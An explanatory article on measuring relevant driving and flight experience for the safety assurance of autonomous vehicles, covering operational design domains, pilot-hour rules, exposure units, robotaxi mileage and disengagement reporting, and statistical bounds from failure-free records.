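# Measuring relevant experience in the assurance of autonomous systems

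## What it means for a system to have relevant experience

Developers of self-driving cars, drones, robots and software agents often support safety claims with totals such as kilometres driven, hours flown or tasks run. Relevant experience is the part of that total that bears on the work the system is about to do. It can be much smaller than the total, and much of the technical work in this field goes into measuring the difference.

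A hypothetical fleet of driverless cars has covered 1,000,000 km without a failure. A failure here is any event the operator has promised to keep rare, such as a collision that injures someone. The operator now plans a regular service, in which it expects a different mix of conditions.

| Conditions | Distance on record | Share of the record | Share of the planned service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 900,000 km | 90% | 50% |
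| Dry night | 70,000 km | 7% | 25% |
| Wet day | 20,000 km | 2% | 15% |
| Wet night | 10,000 km | 1% | 10% |

The million kilometres provide a fair amount of evidence about dry days but much less about wet nights. The first 100,000 km of service will include roughly 10,000 km of wet nights, as many as the fleet has driven in its whole history. Deriving an upper limit on the failure rate from the clean record requires some statistics, some assumptions and agreed terms for the items in the table.

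### The terms

*Assurance* is the work of giving people justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The fleet's stated use is the planned service, a quarter of it in wet conditions, so confidence about a dry-weather service would be irrelevant. Developers usually present the grounds for confidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The fleet's safety case might make one claim for each row of the table and cite the distance in that row as support, which would make it easy to see how little evidence supports the last claim.

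*Exposure* is the amount of operation on record, here 1,000,000 km. For other systems it might be measured in hours, trips or runs. A *situation* is a set of conditions the system has to handle, described at a chosen level of detail. "Wet night" and "a pedestrian in dark clothes steps off the kerb on a wet night" are both situations. The second is also a scenario because it unfolds over time.

The level of detail chosen changes the answers. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) describes a vehicle's surroundings by attributes, each with a set of possible values, and builds the domain from every combination of those values. The fleet's table has two attributes, light and road surface, with two values each, which gives four combinations. Adding road type, with the three values in Shakeri's worked example (motorway, regional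 and rural), raises this to twelve. The fleet's log has no column for road type, so nobody can tell how many of the twelve it contains.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions that engineers designed the system to work in. Shakeri treats it as a subset of the wider domain and specifies it with statements that must all hold: the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, the speed stays below 60 km/h. The fleet's ODD might be "day or night, dry or wet, no snow". For Shakeri, an ODD belongs to one particular system, and changing the system's sensors or design changes its ODD.

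The *target operating domain* is the conditions the system will actually meet where its operator deploys it, whether or not the designers foresaw them. If the fleet's city gets four snowy mornings a year, snow is in the target operating domain but outside the ODD, and somebody has to decide what the cars will do on those mornings.

The *operational profile* is how often each situation comes up in the planned service, and the last column of the table gives it for the fleet. *Coverage* is the share of a stated list of situations that appears in the evidence. The fleet has met all four of its listed conditions, so its coverage is 100%. *Representativeness* is how closely the frequencies in the evidence match the operational profile. The fleet's evidence is poorly representative because only 1% of its distance was on wet nights, compared with 10% in the planned service. Reporting only the full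 coverage would therefore be accurate but misleading. To account for such mismatches, an assessor can credit distance or time according to how informative it is about the planned service. The credited amount is the *relevant exposure*, which is usually less than the raw total.

### Two claims in one word

Suppose an operator says that its autonomous cars "have experience of wet nights". This could mean that the developers used such conditions to build the software, by including recordings of wet nights in the training data, writing requirements for slippery roads, and finding and fixing faults in those conditions. It could also mean that somebody has observed the finished software coping with wet nights. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but the evidence for each is different.

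To support the development claim, the operator needs records of how the software was developed. These would include an inventory of training and tuning data sorted by condition, a record of which data each version was trained on, and design documents showing that the engineers considered conditions such as headlight glare on wet asphalt. These records give a reason to expect good performance, but they do not measure it.

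The performance claim needs test results that state which version ran, in which situations and how many times, what counted as a failure, whether the testers fixed that definition beforehand, and how many failures they saw. The results also need to state whether the engineers had already used those situations in development. If engineers tune the software on recordings from the 10,000 km of wet nights and then replay the same recordings as a test, a clean result mainly shows that the tuning worked on those recordings. Wet-night driving that the engineers had not used in development would be a fairer test.

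The claim that a system encountered a condition during development neither implies nor follows from the claim that it performs well in that condition. Software trained on a huge number of wet-night images may still fail on wet nights, and a car whose main sensor works as well in the dark as in daylight may cope at night even if its development included no night driving. A safety case rests on the performance claim, but the development claim makes good performance more plausible, which helps when test results are scarce.

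### Pilot licensing as a precedent

Regulators have faced a version of this problem with people. The US rules for pilots, which the eCFR's *Part 61* gives as they stood on 8 July 2026, set a total for the airline transport pilot certificate and then refuse to leave it at a total. An applicant in the aeroplane category normally needs 1,500 hours as a pilot. Within them there must be at least:

- 500 hours of cross-country flying, meaning flights that reach a point more than 50 nautical miles from the start
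- 100 hours at night
- 75 hours on instruments, in real or simulated conditions
- 50 hours in the class of aeroplane the applicant wants to fly
- 250 hours in command, or doing the commander's job under supervision

Under the eCFR's eligibility rules, an applicant for the certificate must pass a knowledge test, and must meet the experience requirements before applying for the practical test. The practical test is covered in *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency*. The licensing system therefore assesses a pilot's experience separately from their skill.

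Under the exceptions in the eCFR text, a qualifying military pilot can apply for a restricted certificate with 750 hours, and a graduate with an approved aviation degree can apply with 1,000 or 1,250. The cross-country minimum also drops, to 200 hours. The regulator therefore accepts formal training in place of up to half of the total hours, but it does not reduce the night and instrument minimums.

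Other clauses give partial credit for related experience. Simulator time can supply at most 100 of the total hours. Flight engineers, who sit in the cockpit without flying the aircraft, can count one hour for every three, up to 500. Under a special rule for two light helicopters from the same maker, the Robinson R-22 and R-44, a pilot can qualify to command either model with 200 helicopter hours, including 50 in that model. Up to 25 R-22 hours can count towards the 50 for the R-44, but R-44 hours earn no such credit towards the R-22. Another rule resembles an ODD restriction. People who train and live in Alaska can get a certificate without the night training, but it carries the words "Night flying prohibited", and they have twelve months to complete that training.

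These minimums ensure coverage but do very little to make the experience representative. A hundred night hours out of 1,500 is under 7%, and the rule does not tie that share to the flying an airline will assign. The fleet, with 8% of its distance at night, would pass a rule of the same proportions even though the planned service is 35% night driving. The rule also sets each minimum separately, so a pilot can meet the night and instrument requirements without any set amount of instrument flying at night. Similarly, a fleet could log plenty of driving in rain and in darkness but hardly any in both together.

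Congress extended the requirement for 1,500 total flight hours to airline first officers in 2010, after the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop. Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues point out in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* that both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. The captain had 3,379, but only 111 were on the type that crashed. A total can therefore hide a lack of experience on the relevant type, although these figures do not show that this lack caused the accident.

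Working pilots argue about the rule too. Dingemans (2024), in *Is total flight time the best way to measure pilot competency?*, accepts that hours are easy to count and fairly easy to verify, and that accumulating them exposes pilots to varied flying. But he doubts that years of bush flying make a safer airline first officer than training aimed at the airline cockpit from the start. A logbook covers only one of the nine traits he links to competence, which include decision-making and workload management.

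### Whether hours predict accidents

Accident counts alone do not show how experience affects risk. General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026) reports on the third edition of a book by Paul Craig, a flight instructor and researcher, who finds from 40 years of accident data that pilots are at greatest risk between 50 and 350 flight hours. In the first edition, in 2001, Craig identified that range by counting accidents. But many private pilots have a few hundred hours and few have thousands, so more accidents would occur at the low end even if experience made no difference.

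Knecht (2015), working at the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested for this in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*. He plotted the flight hours of instrument-rated pilots who had not had accidents and got nearly the same hump. The two curves correlated at 0.845, which means that about 71% of the variation in the accident counts could come simply from how many pilots had each number of flight hours.

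Knecht then computed accident rates by sorting 67,687 private and other non-airline pilots into 100-hour bands and dividing the number of pilots in each band who had serious or fatal accidents by the total number in that band. There were 1,868 such accidents over 4.65 years. He fitted one smooth curve to the rates for pilots with an instrument rating and another to the rates for those without. The hump was still there, but broader. The accident rate climbs after certification, peaks, then falls, and relatively high risk may last well beyond 2,000 hours. For a pilot with about 250 hours and no instrument rating, the curve gives roughly a 1 in 150 chance of a serious or fatal accident over the next 100 hours of flying.

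Knecht rightly calls the conclusions tentative. Few pilots have very high hours, so that end of the curve is mostly noise, and he trusts the curve only up to about 250 hours for pilots without the rating and 500 for those with it. The single-point estimate also assumes that everyone flies the same amount each year, which he admits is false for any given pilot. Still, early on, more hours went with more risk per hour, which is evidence against treating experience as a quantity that steadily improves safety. Craig guesses that the cause is overconfidence, because the pilot has mastered the aircraft but has not yet met the rare events.

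In *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement*, Li, Baker and colleagues (2003) followed 3,306 professional pilots, who flew commuter aircraft and air taxis, for about ten years and recorded 66 crashes. Pilots who began with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had a 57% lower crash risk than less experienced pilots, though with so few crashes the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 79%. The benefit levelled off past 10,000 hours.

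### Why a machine's hours may carry over less well

So a pilot's hours are some evidence about risk, though less than the totals suggest. They also support some inference about conditions she has not flown in. A pilot who has never flown in heavy rain has still lived with rain since childhood and knows what it does to a windscreen and a runway. She can notice when the weather is becoming too difficult for her and turn back. She also closely resembles the people in the accident statistics. Li and colleagues find that experienced pilots crash less, and an airline has some grounds for applying that finding to an applicant it has never met, because the applicant learned to fly in much the same way and with the same kind of brain.

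Nobody can assume any of this about a machine. Software that detects pedestrians on dry days might rely on a cue that disappears on a wet road at night, such as the contrast between dark legs and pale asphalt, and its daytime record would look perfect whether or not it did. Statistics from earlier driving systems help only if the new system resembles them in the relevant respects, which needs its own evidence. A car will detect that it has left its ODD only if engineers have built and tested a monitor for that purpose, a function Shakeri discusses as ODD monitoring. The cars in a fleet may also all run the same program and so share the same weaknesses, whereas the weaknesses of a thousand pilots differ.

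People can also transfer skill badly. Flying's *How Flight Hours Translate to Experience* gives the example of a Boeing 747 captain with 20,000 hours flying a small piston aircraft. A fleet can pass one car's lesson to all the others in a software update, which pilots cannot do, and a system developed with very broad data might handle an unfamiliar road better than a newly licensed driver would. But an assessor can assume less about a fleet at the outset. Aviation regulators, who now apply flight-hour tests to some drones as well, have long experience of how people carry skill from one kind of flying to another. The fleet's operator has to demonstrate that experience on dry days carries over to wet nights. Until then, the 10,000 km driven on wet nights is almost the only evidence for a tenth of the planned service.

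## What counts of hours, distance and trips record

Every figure in the fleet's table is a distance. The operator could instead have recorded hours, trips, or how often the emergency brakes had to act or a person took over. The choice of measure can affect which of two systems appears safer.

### Distance

A distance record normally covers only the stretches that the automated system drove itself. It is useful for measuring collision rates, partly because governments publish human crash rates per mile or kilometre, which an assessor can compare with the system's.

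Counting distance gives fast roads a lot of weight. An hour on a motorway at 100 km/h adds five times as much distance as an hour in town at 20 km/h, although the hour in town probably includes many more crossings, cyclists and double-parked vans. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval of its driver-assistance feature Full Self-Driving (Supervised), reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with the feature in 2025. Just over 700 million of those miles were off the highway, and some 80 million, about 4% of the total, were on local access roads.

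City miles also vary in risk. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same areas. The human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, more than three times as many. Waymo therefore weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot make a similar correction for time of day, because the public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

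A rate per mile also depends on what the assessor divides by the miles. Waymo's page gives 5.93 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 makes the robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are. The rate also depends on how serious a crash must be to count. Electrek reports 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles for Tesla's Austin robotaxis up to February 2026, which it says is about four times the human rate. But US operators have to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while most statistics on human drivers include only crashes serious enough for a police report, so some of that gap may come from the definition.

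Operators often advertise miles between crashes instead of crashes per mile, a practice Waymo advises against. An increase of 250,000 miles between crashes halves the crash rate if the starting figure is 250,000, but reduces it by only a quarter if the starting figure is 750,000.

### Operating hours

Hours measure how long the system was on, so they include slow or idle operation that adds little or no distance. Waymo's cars sometimes wait in a parking space with the driving software active. If the operator counts that time, the total can grow all night without the car meeting a single junction. To interpret an hour count, readers need to know which periods the operator includes.

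Hours suit failures that depend on time more than on movement, such as an overheating computer, a program that slowly uses up its memory, or a lost data link. They also suit cars that stop where they should not. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars halted in the road because the traffic lights had gone out, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A car that blocks a lane for forty minutes does more harm the longer it stays there, but adds nothing to the recorded distance.

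Two invented systems show how much the unit can matter. One drives on motorways and the other in a city.

| | Motorway system | City system |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,000,000 km | 200,000 km |
| Average speed | 80 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Operating time | 12,500 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Failures | 10 | 4 |
| Failures per million km | 10 | 20 |
| Failures per 10,000 hours | 8 | 4 |

The motorway system is twice as good per kilometre but twice as bad per hour, because the rate per hour is the rate per kilometre multiplied by the average speed, and the motorway system travels four times as fast. Both rankings are correct. A haulier with goods to move 300 km should use the rate per kilometre, while a control room that needs someone ready to respond at any moment should use the rate per hour. Neither rate shows how the motorway system would perform in the city.

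### Trips

Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million trips that year, and over a million rides a month from the spring. A trip count weights a two-minute ride and a ride to the airport equally. Equal weighting makes sense for failures tied to the trip itself, such as stopping in a dangerous place to let someone out or abandoning a ride halfway. Trips are also the unit closest to what a passenger wants to know, which is whether this ride will go well.

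Trip counts leave out driving without passengers, even though a car can hit a pedestrian whether or not it is carrying anyone. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, of which 32.3 million were with passengers. Nearly half the distance was therefore driven without them.

People also overrate a handful of good trips. Understanding Robots reports that five robotaxi rides in San Francisco in October 2026 (three from Waymo, one each from Tesla and Amazon's Zoox) were all basically flawless, but it rightly draws almost no conclusion from them. Human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even a hundred clean rides would not distinguish an excellent system from a mediocre one. Zoox rides also had to start at one storefront and end at one of about a dozen set destinations, so a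 hundred trips on that service could cover the same few streets repeatedly.

### Demands on a protective function

Some functions, such as emergency braking or a drone's parachute, act only when something has already gone wrong. The useful count for these is the number of *demands*, the occasions on which the function had to act. If the hypothetical fleet needed its emergency brakes 30 times in its million kilometres, only those 30 occasions test whether the brakes work when needed. The remaining distance shows how often they come on without cause.

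Assessors can count ordinary driving tasks in the same way, which gives them results that a mileage total does not show. Tesla ran over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, and each test was an encounter with a particular road element such as a crosswalk or a traffic light. The software passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and did not pass about 77, though Tesla classed no event in the whole programme as safety-critical.

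A count of demands gives an empty roundabout at noon the same weight as a crowded one in the rain, and whoever defines a demand determines how many are counted. The system also affects how many demands it meets. Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking activations with the supervised feature than when people drive its cars with active safety features on. The difference could come from smoother driving or, as Tesla concedes, partly from drivers choosing easier conditions for the feature. In either case, a mile with the feature on tests the emergency brakes less often than a mile of manual driving.

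### The operators' current totals

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The first three places account for about 89% of the total, and Atlanta for about 3%.

Tesla's robotaxi total is much smaller but has grown fast. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and over a million by 3 September, with no breakdown by city. The total was almost two million when the company reported its quarterly results on 21 October, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Those miles came from a restricted set of conditions. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de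 vehículos* (2026) reports that Tesla still had to extend the service to 24 hours a day, faster roads and a wider range of weather, and planned to do so in the rest of 2026.

The supervised total, which Tesla owners build up while they watch the road, passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, according to Carscoops, which cited Tesla's safety page. A month later, a blog post by the vendor Basenor, *Tesla FSD Hits 11.3 Billion Miles*, reported that 4.2 billion of those miles were on city streets. The supervised total is more than 5,000 times the unsupervised one, but its size does not show how far experience with an attentive human in the seat transfers to operation without one.

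Tesla says in *Article 39* that it cannot currently sort its fleet-wide data directly by weather, lighting, traffic density or scene complexity, though it can sort them by class of road. It therefore cannot draw up a four-row table of dry days and wet nights, like the hypothetical fleet's, for its own fleet.

### How many miles Tesla's management says it needs

In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe unsupervised driving. According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), the remark was part of an argument about whether Nvidia could catch up with Tesla. His only stated reason, also reported in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, was that reality has a "super long tail of complexity", meaning a great many kinds of rare situation. He did not say in the post what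 failure rate ten billion miles of data would achieve, or how many of those rare situations the data would contain.

Musk's earlier figure was 6 billion. Electrek says he moved the goalposts. TeslaMagz, a fan site, describes the 6 billion as a hurdle for broad regulatory approval. If so, the two figures were set for different purposes.

Ten billion miles of *training data* describes how the system was developed, not how well it performs. Tesla's conduct does not fit a strict threshold of ten billion miles. It began running a few cars in Austin without a supervisor inside in January 2026, according to Understanding Robots, when the supervised total was a little over 7 billion miles. When the total passed 10 billion in May, customers' cars still required a fully attentive driver. In October, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the self-driving programme, said that the main obstacles to expansion were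 still technological, according to ABC Color.

### Interventions and California's disengagement reports

An intervention count is the number of times a person takes over from the system, usually reported per mile. It is useful early in development, when takeovers happen every day and collisions are too rare to give a useful count. A company can learn something from a fall in its own rate if it keeps its instructions to test drivers fixed.

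Outsiders have often had little data to work with. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla released no intervention data, and that figures from a crowdsourced site suggested at most about 125 miles between interventions. Volunteers supplied those figures, so the result depended on who took part and what each thought worth logging. James points out that Tesla has also not published detailed disengagement data for its unsupervised robotaxis.

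California used to require such reports once a year. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called an intervention a *disengagement*, which the California State Assembly paper defines as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detects a failure or when safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, it meant a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

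A company's rate of driver takeovers depends partly on when it considers a takeover to be required. Suppose two companies test identical software on identical streets for 100,000 km each. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so 50 times. The other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over 5 times. The published rates differ tenfold, and the more careful company looks worse. In practice the streets differ too. Waymo (2023) said that a meaningful comparison between systems must account for road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation, and a single rate per mile includes none of these.

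The reports also left out much of the driving that mattered most. They covered only vehicles on testing permits, so they excluded Waymo's commercial service, which ran on a deployment permit. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, 4.19 million of them with no driver on board to take over.

On 28 April 2026 the DMV abolished the reports. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* the department accepts the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and have little to do with safety. After a 120-day start-up period, manufacturers have to report:

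- system failures that make a test driver take over
- immobilisations, where a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely
- hard braking during testing, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more
- miles driven, every month

Immobilisation reports include how many minutes the car stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. This is a clear improvement, because a stopped car is much easier to define than a driver's unease. The system-failure category is less clear. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The old definition plainly covered a test driver braking because a car with no broken component had misjudged a cyclist's path. Under the new one, somebody has to decide whether that misjudgement is a malfunction.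 The department's list of causes includes the actions of other road users, which suggests a broad reading. If companies read the definition differently, their rates will be as hard to compare as before.

### The case for raw counts

A plain total has limits, but it is easier to collect and audit than more refined measures. The vehicle records it anyway. Waymo publishes its mileage by location and the identifiers of the crash reports it counts, so an outsider can recalculate the crash rates. California discarded disengagements but introduced a raw total of its own, requiring a company to drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can test an ordinary-sized car without one.

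The best argument for raw counts is that they are hard to reinterpret afterwards. Crediting distance by relevance requires judgement, and an operator can bias that judgement once it knows where the failures happened. If one of the fleet's cars crashes on a wet night, the operator might classify the road as flooded, treat flooded roads as a separate category outside the ODD, and conclude that the wet-night record still shows no crashes. It could not so easily remove the crash or the million kilometres from the raw totals. An assessor who wants to use relevant exposure should therefore ask the operator to publish the raw totals as well, and to fix the categories before anyone looks at the failures.

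The operator should also log conditions during each drive. If it kept timestamps, it can convert kilometres into hours years later, but it can add missing road types only if the cars also stored their positions.

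## From a record without failures to a claim about the failure rate

The hypothetical fleet has driven 1,000,000 km without a failure. Dividing zero failures by that distance gives a failure rate of zero, but this is not a credible estimate, because a fleet that fails on average once every two million kilometres would still have a 61% chance of no failures by this point. It is more useful to work out how high the true rate could be before a failure-free record of this length became surprising.

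### The zero-failure bound

If the fleet fails at a constant rate of r per kilometre, its chance of driving one kilometre without a failure is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n kilometres without a failure is (1 − r)^n. When r is small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). At a rate of 1 failure per million km, the chance of driving a million km without a failure is e^(−1), or 37%. At 2 per million it is 14%, and at 3 per million it is 5%.

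Assessors commonly reject a failure rate r if it would give less than a 5% chance of no failures in a record of length n. Solving exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = 2.996, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For the fleet, that is 3 failures per million km, or one every 333,000 km. A record without failures therefore supports a claim that the average distance between failures is at least about a third of the record's length.

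An assessor who wants 99% confidence gets a bound of 4.6 failures per million km, and one who accepts 50% gets 0.7. If the fleet had failed once in its million kilometres, the 95% bound would be 4.7 failures per million km, and with two failures it would be 6.3.

The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 3 per million km, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below 3. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base the same decisions on either. To give a probability for the rate itself, assessors have to state what they believed about it before the driving started.

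### What the bound assumes

The formula is valid only if the failure rate is constant, events are independent, the system is unchanged, and the exposure is drawn from the planned service. The fleet's record can be challenged on all four conditions.

The rate r can be constant even if wet nights are less safe than dry days, as long as the mix of conditions stays the same, because r is the average over that mix. The average must not drift, as it would if the cameras slowly lost focus. The mix must also match the planned service. The fleet's record has too many dry days, so correcting its bound of 3 per million km takes a separate calculation.

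Independence means that, given the failure rate, knowing that one kilometre was failure-free does not help the assessor predict whether the next will be. Suppose that all 10,000 km of wet-night driving came from 200 cars that each drove 50 km during the same evening storm, in the same city and with the same version of the software. The record would then be closer to a single trial of driving in a storm than to 200 independent trials.

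The bound also assumes that the system did not change. If the operator installed new software after 600,000 km, only 400,000 km belong to the current version, and the bound from that distance is 7.5 failures per million km. Zhao and colleagues offer a possible justification for pooling data from both versions. A car may have a simple safety subsystem, containing no machine learning, that catches most of the learned software's errors. The overall failure rate might then stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. They present this as a first approximation, and it needs evidence that the subsystem does catch most failures. They also point out that a fatal crash in testing could force a redesign, which could make the earlier data obsolete.

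### Miles needed for a claim about deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher. The report also considers two harder tasks, estimating a fleet's fatality rate to within 20% and showing that the rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers.

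| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures on record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row requires so many miles because random variation hides small differences. In 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and a fleet that is truly 20% safer would cause about 99. Counts of around 99 vary by about 10 either way, so a gap of 25 is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. The safer fleet would have a 50% chance of passing the test after 5 billion miles and an 80% chance after 11.3 billion. A fleet that is only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

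Kalra and Paddock say that even these totals are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. The rate is an estimate, and it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. They conclude that developers cannot prove a car safe by test driving alone before releasing it. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years just to cover the 275 million miles.

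Fleets have since grown beyond the one in that example. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles nearly equal the distance in the first row. Even if nobody had died, those miles could show at most that the death rate is no worse than the 2013 average for all American roads. That conclusion would also require the system to have stayed the same throughout, which is not true for a company that regularly updates its software.

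Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon who has long studied self-driving car safety, sets a higher requirement. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* (2026), he says Waymo will have to drive a billion miles "before we know how fatalities turn out". Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a similar figure, about 1.1 billion miles, for showing that a fleet has half the human death rate with the same 80% chance of success. Waymo has covered roughly a quarter of that. Koopman adds that most of the data comes from places with relatively good driving conditions, so the remaining miles need to include worse weather.

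Claims about injuries are much easier to support than claims about deaths. The New Republic reports Waymo's figure of 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places. Such crashes are far more common than deaths, so the miles Waymo already has can be enough to detect an effect that large. The number of miles needed depends on how rare the event is, so a total that supports a claim about injuries can be far too small to support one about deaths.

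### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has set much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten. Even the looser target of one failure per billion hours would require three billion failure-free hours under the zero-failure bound, or about 342,000 years for one computer.

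Faster testing can help with some systems. If a computer receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so there is little idle time to remove. Testers also have to work out whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than producing it. Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed doesn't help enough either.

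Redundancy is another way to try to avoid measuring very rare failures directly. Suppose two teams write separate programs, each failing on one flight in 100,000, and a failure matters only if both programs fail at once. If they fail independently, both fail on one flight in ten billion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish this independence by experiment, because testers would have to measure how often both programs fail together, and those events are as rare as the ones they were trying to avoid measuring.

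Butler and Finelli's argument concerns what anyone can learn by running the software and watching it. It doesn't imply that the software is dangerous, and the software may contain no faults.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability critical software needs is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often near or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. A short Bayesian calculation shows why long experience supports only weak claims about reliability. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally probable before testing.

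After t hours without failure, Bayes' theorem weights each failure rate r by exp(−rt), the chance that a system with that rate would run that long without failing. Scaled so that the total probability is 1, the distribution of r becomes t × exp(−rt). A system with rate r has a chance exp(−rs) of surviving another s hours, and averaging this over the distribution gives t/(t + s). A system that has run for t hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another t hours.

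The same formula works for distance. The fleet has a 50% chance of driving a second million kilometres without a failure and a 91% chance of completing its first 100,000 km of service without one. An operator who wanted a 99% chance of driving the next million kilometres without a failure would need to have already driven 99 million without one.

A uniform prior also makes the rate 95% likely to be below 3/n, which matches the classical bound. The prior is odd, though, because it gives a rate between 1 and 2 failures per kilometre the same weight as one between 0 and 1, and no engineer would put a car that fails that often on the road. A prior that favours low rates would make the rate more likely to be below 3/n, but someone would have to justify its shape. With no failures on record, the data can do little to correct a wrong prior.

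### Conservative Bayesian inference

One response is *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor uses only the part of a prior they can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao and colleagues applied it to road testing in a 2019 paper, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended the work in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Both papers use the RAND example, where the question is how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is no worse than a human driver.

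1. The assessor states a partial belief. Here it is 90% confidence that the cars have met their engineering goal, a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. The assessor does not say how the 90% spreads out below the goal or how the other 10% spreads out above it. The only other input is a floor of one death per 10^15 miles, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.
2. Infinitely many complete priors fit this belief, and the method considers all of them.
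3. It then finds the prior that leaves the least confidence in the claim. For a clean record, this worst case has just two points. The whole 90% sits exactly at the goal, the highest rate the belief allows. The other 10% sits just above the human death rate, where the claim is barely false and a clean record has the most trouble ruling it out.
4. Finally, the method updates this worst case on the miles driven. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the good car, and 95% confidence needs 19 to 1. The clean record therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles.

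This compares with 275 million for RAND, a saving of three quarters. But if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the goal, the odds begin at 1 to 9, the record has to multiply them by 171, and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. In general,

miles needed = ln(required odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ (claimed rate − goal rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from even odds, the formula gives 273 million miles, nearly the RAND figure. So the method saves miles only for someone who already thinks it more likely than not that the cars are 100 times safer than people. At 95% prior confidence it would ask for no miles at all.

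The fleet's operator could use the same formula. Suppose it wants to claim at most 1 failure per million km, and its engineers aimed for 1 per 100 million km. The classical bound would require 3 million km without a failure, and the fleet has 1 million.

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Confidence in the claim after 1,000,000 clean km |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 90% | 96% |

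With a strong prior, the fleet passes with 96% confidence. The prior alone gave 90%, however, and the million kilometres of driving added the other six percentage points.

The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles the cars drive without failure. The assessor expressed no belief about how far below the goal the failure rate might lie, so in the worst case the rate equals the goal.

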